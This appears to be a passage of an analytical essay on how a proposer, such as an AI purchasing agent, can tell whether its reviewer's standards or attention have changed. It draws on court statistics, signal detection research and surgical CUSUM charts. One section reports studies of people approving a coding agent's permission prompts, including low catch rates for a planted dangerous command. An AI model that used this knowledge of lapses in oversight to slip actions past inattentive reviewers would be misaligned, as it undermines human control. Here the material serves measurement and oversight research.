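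Selection seems to be real, but its strength varies. Experts who reviewed the files of medical malpractice claims found that 10% of the claims involving an error had gone to trial, compared with 23% of the others. Waldfogel found that win rates were close to 50% where few cases went to trial and far from 50% where many did. In a set of New York cases, however, settlements were almost identical to what plaintiffs could expect from a trial, which suggests little or no selection.

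A lasting change in a rejection rate is some evidence that something has changed, though Gelbach's example shows that it can suggest the wrong direction of change. A steady rate is poor evidence that standards have stayed the same, especially if the proposer predicts verdicts well.

### Cases already in progress

*The Problem of Measuring Legal Change, with Application to Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (Hubbard, 2012) avoids part of this problem by using lawsuits that were already under way when a court changed its standard without warning. Lawsuits take months, so there are many such cases. Their plaintiffs decided to sue while the old standard applied and couldn't adapt that decision to the new one.

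Klerman had used a similar unexpected change to study thirteenth-century private prosecutions. The parties could at first settle these cases, but judges later began to take jury verdicts even in settled cases. For a while, the parties kept settling under the old expectations. In that period, juries found 37% of defendants guilty in settled cases, compared with 82% in contested cases.

Hubbard applied the idea to *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, which the US Supreme Court decided on 21 May 2007. A defendant in a federal lawsuit can file a *motion to dismiss*, which asks the judge to end the case because the complaint doesn't state a valid claim. Since 1957, judges had been supposed to refuse unless the plaintiff clearly could not prove any set of facts that would justify a remedy. In *Twombly*, the Court dropped that rule and required the complaint to include enough facts to make the claim plausible.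 Neither side had raised the issue, so lawyers had little reason to prepare for the change.

Many commentators expected a sharp rise in dismissals, especially in civil rights cases. An early study by Hannon seemed to support this. Judges granted 41.7% of motions to dismiss in civil rights opinions that cited the old precedent and 52.9% in those that cited *Twombly*. Hubbard found that the difference was no longer statistically significant after he corrected an error in the analysis. He also points out that opinions citing a fifty-year-old case directly are unlikely to be typical.

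His own model has two thresholds. A plaintiff needs a fairly strong case to win, but only a modest one to survive a motion to dismiss. By Priest and Klein's reasoning, people mostly sue over disputes near the higher threshold, which leaves few lawsuits near the lower one. Defendants therefore seldom file motions to dismiss. Researchers at the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, found such motions in only 4% to 6% of cases.

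Now suppose the Court raises the lower threshold while the set of lawsuits stays fixed. If case quality follows a bell curve centred on the higher threshold, moving the lower one from 2.5 to 2 standard deviations below the centre triples the density of cases around it. Defendants file more motions. Judges grant roughly the same share of them as before, because the two sides still fight only over the close ones, but the share of all lawsuits that end in dismissal goes up. This gives different predictions for cases already in progress:

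| Hypothesis | Share of motions granted | Share of lawsuits dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| The standard changed and litigants did not adjust | Rises | Rises |
| The standard changed and litigants adjusted | About the same | Rises |
| The standard did not change | About the same | About the same |

To test the first prediction, Hubbard used 12,717 published opinions on motions to dismiss from the year before *Twombly* and the year after. Legal databases list opinions by ruling date, so he matched docket numbers to court records to find when each case began. The main test covered 10,288 opinions in cases that began before *Twombly*. The share of motions granted started at about 50% and was about one percentage point lower after the decision, a difference that chance could easily explain. The data ruled out a rise of more than about 1.3 points.

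That result fits the second and third rows of the table equally well, so the share of lawsuits dismissed matters more. Hubbard used records of every federal civil lawsuit since 1978 to compare 17,223 cases, some filed between 6 April and 21 May 2006 and the rest on the same dates in 2007. All of them began before *Twombly*, but judges would have ruled on motions to dismiss after it only in the 2007 group. About 1.9% of the 2006 group ended in dismissal, and the 2007 rate was 0.2 points lower. The data ruled out an increase of more than 0.13 points, or about one lawsuit in 770. For civil rights cases, where the sample was smaller, the limit was 0.4 points. Hubbard concluded that *Twombly* had not changed how judges decided these motions.

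The evidence has some gaps. The court records don't separate dismissals from later judgments based on the evidence, so Hubbard had to infer the type from how long each case lasted. Longer time windows gave no clear sign of a rise either, but his records stopped in 2008, too early to detect a slow change, and the decision could still have had a large effect on a small group of cases. Federal Judicial Center researchers found that defendants filed motions to dismiss in 6.2% of cases in 2009–2010, up from 4.0% in 2005–2006, while judges granted about the same share of the motions. This resembles what Hubbard's model predicts after a real change. But the Court had reaffirmed *Twombly* in another case in 2009, and by then plaintiffs had had time to adapt.

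### A rule for proposals drafted before a suspected change

A purchasing agent can make the same comparison if it records when it drafted each order and when the manager judged it. Suppose a new finance director starts on 1 September, and the agent suspects that the manager has become stricter as a result. The agent should submit all the unjudged orders it drafted before that date, without revising them. It can then compare the rejections with those in an earlier batch drafted and judged before September.

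The date should come from something other than the verdicts. If three rejections in early September made the agent suspicious, those three can't also count as confirmation. The agent should also record any order it withdraws from the batch. Hubbard measured dismissals against all the lawsuits in his sample, including settled ones. An agent that withdrew its boldest orders without recording them would remove the ones most likely to show a change.

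The main limitation is the size of the backlog. If the manager takes a week to respond, the agent has about 120 orders waiting. If it treats four or more rejections among them as a sign of tightening, it would wrongly flag an unchanged manager about 3% of the time and detect a doubling of the rejection rate to 2% only 22% of the time. It would detect a rise to 5% about 85% of the time. To detect a doubling with similar reliability, the agent would need about 1,000 waiting orders, which is more than eight weeks of work.

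The test is stronger if the agent had already removed every order above the old boundary of 2.326, because then even one rejection is unexpected. With the boundary now at 2.054, a backlog of 120 such orders would contain at least one rejection about 70% of the time. The agent could not use the same backlog to detect a loosening.

Submitting a backlog unchanged carries some risk, because the manager may miss orders that now lie beyond the boundary.

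### The surveillance court's two sets of figures

A first draft is often the only version that the proposer hasn't yet adapted to the reviewer, and official records may leave it out. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may carry out wiretaps and searches to gather foreign intelligence. Under its rules, the government must submit a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court may raise concerns about the draft, and the government can revise it or drop it before filing a final, signed version.

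For 2017, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted 1,614 applications. The court denied 26 in full and 50 in part, modified the orders in another 391 and granted 1,147 without substantive changes. The office counts an application as denied if the government abandoned it after learning that the court would not grant it. It also counts changes to a proposed order that resulted from the court's assessment of the draft. The Justice Department counts only the outcomes of final applications, after these revisions and withdrawals.

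The figures for 2025 show how much difference this makes. In a letter to Congress, the Department of Justice (2026) gave both sets of numbers for surveillance and searches. By the courts' count, the government proposed 257 applications, of which the court modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. By the Department's count, the government filed 254 final applications, three fewer, matching the three full denials. Of these, 250 included requests for electronic surveillance, and the court approved all 250, modifying eight. The court changed or denied 39% of the proposals but modified only about 3% of the final applications for electronic surveillance.

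Another official count omits full denials in the same way. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted 1,184 orders based on probable cause in 2018. The courts' office listed 1,211 applications for such orders and 27 full denials, which leaves 1,184.

The next table gives the courts' figures for surveillance and searches from the annual reports for 2017 through 2024, and the figures in the Department's letter for 2025. It leaves out other kinds of request, such as those for business records, so the 2017 numbers are lower than the totals above.

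| Year | Applications | Modified | Denied in part | Denied in full | Share changed or denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,372 | 353 | 47 | 24 | 31% |
| 2018 | 1,142 | 245 | 40 | 27 | 27% |
| 2019 | 863 | 224 | 37 | 16 | 32% |
| 2020 | 489 | 121 | 22 | 12 | 32% |
| 2021 | 391 | 97 | 20 | 3 | 31% |
| 2022 | 324 | 80 | 16 | 7 | 32% |
| 2023 | 329 | 71 | 13 | 1 | 26% |
| 2024 | 308 | 64 | 15 | 0 | 26% |
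| 2025 | 257 | 82 | 15 | 3 | 39% |

From 2017 to 2024, the number of applications fell by more than three quarters, yet the share that the court changed or denied stayed between 26% and 32%. That could mean that the court's standards were stable, or that the government kept adjusting to them. In 2025 the share jumped to 39%. If applications were independent, chance would produce a difference this large between two years about once in a thousand comparisons. But they may not be, because a judge can modify dozens of orders at once by adding the same reporting requirement to each.

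A stricter court or a government that asked for bolder orders could explain the jump, and annual totals can't distinguish these explanations. To apply Hubbard's method, a researcher would need to know when the government drafted each application and when the court assessed it.

Even the courts' figures omit some of the government's adjustments. They don't include changes that the government makes to its own application, such as adding facts to support probable cause, unless the court's review also changes the proposed order. They also can't include requests that government lawyers never draft because they expect a refusal. In three matters in 2017, the court told the government that it was considering appointing an outside adviser on a new legal question, and the government dropped or changed all three applications so that the question no longer arose. The courts' office reported four more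 such matters from 2018 to 2020 and none from 2021 to 2024.

Comparisons with earlier decades are harder still. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* explains that the courts' figures begin with 2015, when Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act and required the office to publish them. The office has listed partial denials separately only since its report for 2016. For years before 2015, researchers have to rely on the Justice Department's letters.

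The Department of Justice (2003) reported 1,228 applications for 2002, two of which the court "approved as modified". The 391 modifications in 2017 make the court look about 150 times as likely to change an order as in 2002, but much of that difference could come from counting drafts. The Department's own figure for 2025, eight modifications in 250 applications, is a fairer comparison, although the categories may still not match. The government appealed the two modified orders of 2002 as partial denials, a category the courts' office would now count separately.

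## Does the absence of rejections mean approval or inattention?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the manager rejects every order beyond the boundary. A busy manager will approve some of those orders without noticing anything wrong. If $s$ is the share of orders beyond the boundary, $c$ is the catch rate and the manager never rejects an acceptable order by mistake, the rejection rate is

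$$r = s \times c.$$

A rejection rate of 1% could mean that 1% of orders lie beyond the boundary and the manager catches them all. It could equally mean that 2% do and the manager catches half, or that 20% do and the manager catches one in 20. If verdicts are independent, the probability of a particular sequence of $n$ verdicts with $R$ rejections is

$$(sc)^R\,(1-sc)^{\,n-R},$$

which depends only on the product $sc$. Halving the share and doubling the catch rate leaves the probability of every possible record unchanged, so no statistic computed from approvals and rejections can separate the two.

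A long run of approvals is weaker evidence than it seems. By the rule of three, 300 approvals with no rejections put the rejection rate below about 1%. If the manager catches every order beyond the boundary, the boundary must be above 2.33. If the manager catches only 5% of them, up to 20% of all orders could lie beyond the boundary, and it could be as low as 0.84.

Stricter preferences and reduced attention can also cancel out. If the manager tightens the boundary so that 2% of orders cross it instead of 1%, but catches only half of them instead of all, the rejection rate stays at 1%.

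### Sensitivity and criterion

Managers also reject some acceptable orders by mistake. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions of this kind, combines both types of error into two measures. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is how well a reviewer can tell bad items from good ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence the reviewer wants before calling an item bad. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, give the standard formulas. With $c$ as the catch rate and $f$ as the share of acceptable items that the reviewer wrongly rejects,

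$$d' = z(c) - z(f), \qquad \text{criterion} = -\frac{z(c)+z(f)}{2},$$

where $z$ turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal distribution. A criterion of zero means no bias, and a positive one means a bias towards approval. Here are three imaginary managers:

| Manager | Catch rate | Acceptable orders rejected | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 |
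| Reluctant to reject | 50% | 2.3% | 2 | 1 |
| Distracted | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 |

The reluctant and distracted managers both miss half of the bad orders. The reluctant manager can judge orders as well as the careful one but wants stronger evidence before rejecting one. The distracted manager has become worse at telling good orders from bad.

The boundary determines which orders the manager wants to stop, and the criterion is how sure the manager has to be that an order is one of them before stopping it. The two are easy to confuse because raising the criterion lets more bold orders through, just as loosening the boundary would, even though the manager hasn't changed their mind about what the company should buy.

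Mistaken rejections matter more when bad orders are rare. If 1% of orders are beyond the boundary and the manager rejects all of them, along with 1% of the acceptable ones, about half of all rejections are mistakes.

### Permission prompts for a coding agent

The best data on this problem come from the coding agent Claude Code. Its users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans. Less than five months earlier, in March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. If Anthropic calculated both figures in the same way, the rejection rate for these prompts fell from 7% to 3%. This could be because users became more permissive, the commands became safer, or users read the prompts less carefully.

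Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click without reading, and contrasts it with the closer scrutiny that plans receive. The two rates alone can't establish inattention, because perfectly attentive users would produce the same numbers if 3% of commands and 39% of plans were unacceptable. A plan contains many decisions, so users have more to object to. Anthropic also accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

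Anthropic's experiment with a planted command measured the catch rate directly. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it was harmless because only the text was different. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command overall, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

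With a sample this large, chance could move the overall figure by only about two percentage points, but the figure may not hold for other reviewers. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command, so real users may be more careful. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated may pay more attention than usual. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, the late group would contain more careless people.

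Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so we can't calculate their sensitivity and criterion. If they rejected 3% of safe commands, the same rate at which ordinary users reject prompts, their sensitivity would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, making them poor at spotting danger and strongly inclined to approve. After 50 prompts, their sensitivity would be about 0.2, barely better than guessing.

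Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. The post announced that auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews commands instead of the user, would become the default on most plans, and the case for that change is stronger if people perform badly. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, though Anthropic built it to stop clearly dangerous commands like these. Still, the gap between the classifier and the testers is too large for modest flaws in the test's design to explain. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

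Records from real use give the experiment some support. An AI grader reviewed sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the people who chose auto mode may have differed from the others in their work or habits.

Reviewers do much better when they expect danger. In *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, Wauters (2026) analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approved or denied an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two thirds of them. Players knew that the point of the game was to find threats, so the difference from 13.6% has more than one cause. Still, the catch rate depends on the task as well as the person.

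In auto mode, a record of rejections also provides less evidence of an individual user's preferences. The classifier blocks actions under rules that are largely Anthropic's, and users see fewer prompts, so they have fewer chances to reject anything.

### How inattention lengthens the delay

Suppose the purchasing agent files only orders that the manager accepts, and the manager then tightens the boundary so that 1% of these orders fall outside it. The average number of orders up to the first rejection is $1/(0.01c)$. The table also shows how many unwanted orders the manager approves before then.

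| Catch rate | Orders until first rejection | Time at 120 orders a week | Unwanted orders approved first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 6 days | 0 |
| 13.6% | 735 | 6 weeks | 6 |
| 5% | 2,000 | 17 weeks | 19 |

The wait is often much longer than the average. One time in 20, it exceeds about 300 orders at full attention, 2,200 at a catch rate of 13.6% and 6,000 at 5%.

Inattention slows the CUSUM by a similar factor. With full attention, it needed about 670 orders to detect a rise in the rejection rate from 1% to 2%. At a constant catch rate of 13.6%, the same change in the boundary would raise the rejection rate only from 0.136% to 0.272%. With the same average number of rejections between false alarms, detection would take about 4,900 orders, or 41 weeks.

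These figures assume that every unwanted order has the same chance of being caught. We can't confirm this from Anthropic's experiment, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. Every tester may have had a 13.6% chance of noticing it, or about one in seven may have read every prompt while the others read none. In the second case, an agent working for a careful tester would get its first rejection after 100 orders, while an agent working for an inattentive one would never get any. Wauters found that 7% of players approved every prompt, as the inattentive testers would.

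Fatigue can also hide a tightening. If the catch rate falls from 17% to 5% during a session and the boundary stays the same, the rejection rate drops by 71%. If the boundary also tightens from 2.326 to about 1.8, the share of orders beyond it becomes 3.4 times as large and the rejection rate stays level. The agent can partly correct for fatigue by comparing verdicts from the same stage of different sessions, such as the first ten orders each morning.

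### People miss rare targets

Reviewers also tend to catch a smaller share of bad items when those items become rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which the share of targets people missed rose from 10% to between 30% and 40% when targets became rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a simulated baggage search in which the share of targets people missed quadrupled when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 1%.

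Part of the explanation is that people want more evidence before they report a target. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of skin-lesion images, points out that they also tend to give up the search sooner. A manager who hasn't seen a bad order for weeks might skim each order and assume any odd detail is fine.

Professional experience doesn't seem to keep people from missing more problems when problems are rare. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, asked people to compare a face with the photograph on an identity document. Depending on the group, 10%, 50% or 90% of the documents belonged to someone else. When mismatches were rare, people accepted a larger share of them. Those who said they checked documents for a living, such as bouncers, police officers and border guards, showed the same pattern.

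Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches with rare targets, present in 1% to 30% of cases, and searches with targets in about half. When targets were rare, people's criterion shifted towards "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, while their sensitivity showed no consistent change. They therefore missed more targets mainly because they were more reluctant to report them, like the second manager in the table.

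The shift was larger by about one standard deviation when people found out after every case whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was no target, so people learn not to expect one.

The true effect may be somewhat smaller than 1.8. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include, and small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when researchers leave weak results unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a more likely explanation, and they expect future studies to find a shift in the same direction. Few of the experiments used targets rarer than 1%, so the size of the effect is uncertain for a manager who sees one bad order in several hundred.

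### People widen a category when examples become rare

People can also become stricter when the thing they are looking for becomes rare. David Levari and his colleagues showed people dots ranging from blue to purple and asked whether each one was blue. When blue dots became less common, people began to call some of the purplish ones blue. The same thing happened with threatening faces and with research proposals, which are closer to a principal's work. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people started to condemn ambiguous ones. The researchers named this effect *prevalence-induced concept change*.

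Whether people become stricter or more lenient seems to depend largely on feedback. Lyu and colleagues explain that people without feedback have to estimate how common targets are from their own answers. If they keep saying "no", either targets are rare or they are saying "no" too often. Those who suspect they are saying "no" too often may start to say "yes" to doubtful cases.

They tested this with images of white blood cells, some of which were blast cells, a frequent sign of leukaemia. The analysis covered 25 novices and 21 laboratory professionals, who saw each image for two seconds and decided whether it showed a blast cell. Everyone completed one block with feedback after each answer and another without it. In each block, blast cells appeared in half of the first 120 images and 20% of the remaining 240.

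With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report a blast cell after the share fell, though the professionals changed less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly. The averages moved slightly towards reporting more blast cells in three of the four groups, but this could easily be chance. Concept change may therefore be weaker for complex medical images than for coloured dots.

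Novices who had the feedback block first began the next block with a strong bias against reporting blast cells and kept it throughout, even though half of the images now showed blast cells. A manager who has spent a year reviewing safe orders may likewise be slow to adjust when the agent starts filing worse ones.

In another medical study, *Hip fracture or not?*, experts were more willing to report a fracture when fractures were common, while novices were more willing when they were rare. This difference was only just statistically significant.

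### A boundary that moves because proposals improved

These experiments suggest that a proposer can move the principal's applied boundary just by making better proposals. As the purchasing agent learns what the manager dislikes, bad orders become rare, and the manager may start to judge the remaining ones differently, even if the manager's underlying preferences haven't changed.

The direction probably depends on what the manager is looking for and what happens after each verdict. If the danger is clear, such as a forged invoice, and approved orders nearly always turn out well, these conditions produce the low-prevalence effect, and the manager will probably miss more bad orders. If the standard is vague, such as "unnecessary spending", and nobody tells the manager whether a verdict was right, concept change is more likely. The evidence for the low-prevalence effect is much stronger in realistic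 tasks.

If an agent responds to every rejection by becoming more cautious, concept change could cause further rejections and make it more cautious still. In an extreme case, a manager always rejects the boldest 1% of the orders that arrive. If the agent's average boldness falls from 0 to −0.5, the manager's boundary drops from 2.326 to 1.826, and the manager now rejects an order scoring 2.0 that would have passed before. The agent becomes more cautious again, and the boundary drops further. Real people shift their standards only part of the way, so the process would probably slow down or stop, but the agent could still give up many orders that the manager once wanted.

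The low-prevalence effect should be more self-correcting. When the manager misses bad orders, the agent sees fewer rejections and may become bolder, which makes bad orders common enough for the manager to notice them again, although the company pays for the unwanted purchases in the meantime.

In either case, the agent shouldn't assume that the latest verdicts reflect a new preference. It could show the manager a newly rejected order next to a similar one the manager approved six months earlier, and ask which verdict to follow.

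### Measuring the catch rate with test items

A company can estimate the catch rate by inserting *test items*, which have a known correct verdict. (A boundary probe, whose correct verdict nobody knows yet, measures the principal's standard rather than the reviewer's attention.) The dangerous command in Anthropic's study was a test item. As in that study, the company should make sure that approving a test item has no effect, for example by using a supplier account that can't receive money.

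Suppose the manager's rejection rate falls from 1% in spring to 0.5% in autumn. The manager caught 18 of 20 test items in spring but only nine of 20 in autumn. Dividing each rejection rate by the catch rate gives the estimated share of orders beyond the boundary:

$$\frac{1\%}{0.90} \approx 1.1\%, \qquad \frac{0.5\%}{0.45} \approx 1.1\%.$$

The fall in attention is enough to explain the fall in rejections. If the manager had caught 18 items both times, the fall in rejections would have meant that the share of items beyond the boundary had halved, either because the manager had become more permissive or because the agent had become more cautious.

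Twenty test items give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If a manager catches nine of them, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from 23% to 68%, so the share of orders beyond the boundary could be from 0.7% to 2.2%. That range doesn't account for chance variation in the rejections themselves. Test items are much better at detecting a collapse in attention. If the manager catches none of the 20, the catch rate is almost certainly below 14%.

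The company also has to choose test orders that are clearly unacceptable, since otherwise it wouldn't know the correct verdict. If the manager's threshold tightens from 2.326 to 2.054, only the manager knows that an order scoring 2.2 should now fail, so nobody else can use it as a test. The manager may catch every outrageous test order and still overlook orders just beyond the new threshold, which are the ones that would reveal the change. The measured catch rate is therefore probably too high for orders between the two thresholds.

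### Restoring attention with test items

Test items may also make reviewers more attentive by making bad items seem more common. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find a letter T among similar shapes. The T was present in 10% of ordinary trials. Adding 50 test trials, each with a T and followed by feedback, to 250 ordinary trials helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials. Whether the test trials came together or at random intervals made no clear difference.

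The benefit was limited to the kinds of target in the test trials. When students had to look for both a T and an O, but all the test trials contained the same letter, they became better at finding that letter and no better at finding the other. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen most often in the tests, which may explain the result. Similarly, a manager who gets test orders from suspicious suppliers may become better at spotting such suppliers but no better at noticing unfavourable contract terms.

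In a further experiment, some students received no feedback on the test trials. The trials raised the share of targets found from 69% to 74%, and the improvement didn't differ reliably between students with and without feedback. Becker and colleagues concluded that the trials worked mainly by making targets seem more common. The gain required one test trial for every three ordinary ones, which would mean 40 extra orders a week for the purchasing manager.

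Chen and Howe had less encouraging results in a simulation of breast screening. Their participants, mostly undergraduates, searched noisy images, 4% of which contained a target. In the standard arrangement, two people read each image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person read each image, and extra images, all with targets, raised the share containing one to 44%. Reviewers then checked the positive findings.

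When the targets were fuzzy discs that resembled tumours, the extra images probably helped people find more of them. But the share of target-free images that people wrongly said contained a target nearly tripled, to about 20%. Sensitivity, the ability to tell images with targets from images without them, did not improve, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial. An earlier experiment with letters gave only weak signs of better sensitivity.

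The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Chen and Howe compared test items with double reading, so they didn't measure how much the items would help a single reader. Becker and colleagues used letters that students almost never mistook for anything else. Wrong reports stayed below about 2%, so a shift in criterion could do little harm. A principal's difficult cases are probably more like the fuzzy discs, because orders near a boundary look much like the acceptable ones below it. Test items would then increase the catch rate partly by making the manager more suspicious of everything.

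Adding test items can make it look as if the manager has tightened the boundary when they haven't. Suppose 1% of orders are beyond the boundary, and the manager catches half of them and wrongly rejects 0.5% of the others. The rejection rate is about 1%. The company then introduces test items, which raise the catch rate to 60% and the rate of mistaken rejections to 1.5%. The rejection rate on real orders rises to about 2.1%, roughly what the agent would see if the manager had moved the boundary from 2.326 to 2.054 and caught everything.

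Airports already use test items on a large scale. Threat Image Projection, which many countries require, adds pictures of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners when they have found one. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training. Becker and colleagues cite research that found higher detection rates in airports with the system than in those without it. However, the detailed performance data are secret, so outsiders can't judge which settings work best. A company that adopts the idea should keep the share and type of test items constant while it compares rejection rates over time. Otherwise, the agent may mistake a change in the testing programme for a change in the manager's preferences.

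## Which records show a moved boundary before the rejection rate does?

Counting rejections gives each one equal weight. The agent learns little if the manager refuses a warehouse lease, but if the manager refuses a box of printer paper, something has probably changed. An agent that records how bold each order was, how long the manager took to decide, and what the manager edited or asked about can often notice a moved boundary much sooner than one that only counts rejections.

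### How bold the order was

If the agent knows that the boundary was exactly 2.326 and that the manager never makes mistakes, an order scoring 2.2 should pass, so a single rejection of it proves that the boundary has tightened. With a new boundary of 2.054, one order in 100 falls between the old and new boundaries, so the first such rejection takes 100 orders on average. If the boundary has instead loosened to 2.576, one order in 200 falls between the two, and a single approval there proves the change, provided the agent still files such orders. Counting rejections took about 670 orders to detect the tightening and 1,420 to detect the loosening. It also caused occasional false alarms, which can't happen here because a perfectly consistent manager who hasn't changed never gives a surprising verdict.

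In practice the agent has to estimate the boundary, but a sharp one is easy to locate because it lies between the boldest approved order and the mildest rejected one. After 1,000 orders, the gap between those two orders averages about 0.075 points, much less than the width of either changed band. The agent's estimate of the rejection rate from the same orders could be off by a factor of two.

Boldness scores also help separate the three explanations for a rejection rate that has fallen to 0.5%. If the agent has become more cautious, it files fewer orders above 2.326, but the manager still rejects all of them. If the manager has loosened the boundary to 2.576, orders between 2.326 and 2.576 pass, but the manager still rejects those above 2.576. If the manager now catches only half of the bad orders, some pass at every score above 2.326. About one order in 400 would then score above 2.576 and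 pass, which wouldn't happen if the manager had only loosened the boundary.

A manager's inattention weakens the evidence for a loosened boundary more than the evidence for a tightened one. It delays the first unexpected rejection after a tightening, but that rejection is still convincing. An approval just above the old boundary no longer proves that the boundary has loosened, because the manager may have missed the order.

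### When the boundary is blurred

When the manager is inconsistent near the boundary $b$, the logistic curve introduced earlier gives the chance of rejecting an order with score $x$ as

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x-b)}},$$

where a larger $k$ means a sharper boundary. The calculations below use $k = 10$, which matches the inconsistent manager in the earlier example.

To find the best statistic for a small change, write $y_i = 1$ if the manager rejects order $i$ and $y_i = 0$ otherwise. The log-likelihood of the whole record is

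$$\ell(b) = \sum_i \left[y_i \ln r(x_i) + (1-y_i)\ln(1-r(x_i))\right].$$

Its derivative with respect to $b$ simplifies to $-k\sum_i (y_i - r(x_i))$. Lowering the boundary by a small amount $\delta$ therefore improves the fit by about

$$k\delta \sum_i \left(y_i - r(x_i)\right),$$

which is proportional to the number of actual rejections minus the number the agent expected. If the agent files milder orders, the expected number falls along with the actual number, so its own caution doesn't look like a change in the manager.

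For a larger change, the agent can use the exact likelihoods. Moving a logistic boundary multiplies the odds of rejection by the same factor for every order, $R = e^{k\delta}$. For the tightening from 2.326 to 2.054, $R$ is about 15. If $p$ is an order's chance of rejection under the old boundary, a rejection adds $\ln\frac{R}{1-p+Rp}$ to the CUSUM and an approval adds $\ln\frac{1}{1-p+Rp}$, which is negative. The table compares the two ways of scoring a rejection.

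| Boldness | Old chance of rejection | Actual minus expected, if rejected | CUSUM score, if rejected | CUSUM score, if approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.03% | 1.00 | 2.72 | −0.004 |
| 2.0 | 3.7% | 0.96 | 2.30 | −0.42 |
| 2.326 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.63 | −2.09 |
| 2.6 | 94% | 0.06 | 0.06 | −2.66 |

When the manager rejects an order that scores 2.6, the agent learns almost nothing about whether the boundary has moved, because it already expected that rejection under the old boundary. A rejection at 1.5 gives more than 40 times as much evidence of a move.

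By the approximations used for counting, an alarm height of about 4.9 keeps false alarms 10,000 orders apart. Two rejections at 1.5 are enough to reach it, whereas the counting CUSUM needed at least six rejections. These are the approximate delays when the agent keeps filing the same mix of orders:

| Method | Tightening to 2.054 | Loosening to 2.576 |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rejections | 670 orders | 1,420 orders |
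| Boldness scores, blurred boundary | 250 orders | 550 orders |
| Boldness scores, sharp boundary | 100 orders | 200 orders |

The counting figures are for the sharp boundary, but counting takes about as long with a blurred one because blurring hardly changes the overall rejection rates. At 120 orders a week, the agent would notice the tightening after about two weeks instead of five or six.

The large score for rejecting a routine order is reliable only if the curve is accurate. Managers also reject routine orders for reasons unrelated to boldness, such as a duplicate request. If this happens to one order in 200, a rejection at 1.5 should add only about 0.53 to the sum. An agent that ignored such rejections when fitting the curve would raise many false alarms.

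*Concept Drift Monitoring and Diagnostics of Supervised Learning Models via Score Vectors* (2020) extends the idea to models with several inputs. The method keeps a separate average for each model parameter, so the purchasing agent could have one for boldness and one for each supplier. Under fairly general conditions, these averages shift if and only if the relation between the inputs and the verdicts changes. The method can therefore detect a change that leaves the model's error rate the same. For example, if the manager stops objecting to one supplier and starts rejecting just as many orders from another, total rejections still match the expected number, but the first supplier has fewer than expected and the second has more.

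### Lessons from monitoring surgeons

Hospitals have used this kind of adjustment for years, because a surgeon who takes difficult cases will lose more patients than one who takes easy ones. *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts* (Steiner, Cook and colleagues, 2000) introduced a CUSUM that gives each operation a score based on the patient's risk before surgery. Its formula is the same as the one for the purchasing agent's sum, with deaths in place of rejections.

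They tested the method on 6,994 heart operations at a British centre between 1992 and 1998, after which 461 patients died within 30 days. A model fitted to the first two years of data gave each patient an estimated risk of death, ranging from 2.5% to 86%. In the chart for detecting a doubling of the odds of death, a death in the lowest risk group added 0.67 to the running total, while the death of a much sicker patient added 0.26.

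Without the adjustment, the charts made trainee surgeons appear to perform unusually well and an experienced surgeon appear to have become worse. Adjustment removed both signals, because the trainees had been operating on easier cases. An agent that has begun filing milder orders could make the same mistake and conclude that its manager has become more lenient.

Steiner and colleagues also compared the likelihood scores with a simpler CUSUM of actual minus expected deaths. They set both to average 9,600 patients between false alarms. When the odds of death doubled, the likelihood version took 215 patients on average and the simpler one took 485. An approximation shows why. With $\varepsilon = \ln R$, the likelihood score for a small change is about

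$$\varepsilon(y-p) - \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2 p(1-p).$$

The first term is the difference between the actual and expected outcome. The second is always negative and pulls the sum back towards zero while nothing has changed. The simpler sum lacks the second term, so it wanders further by chance and needs a higher alarm limit.

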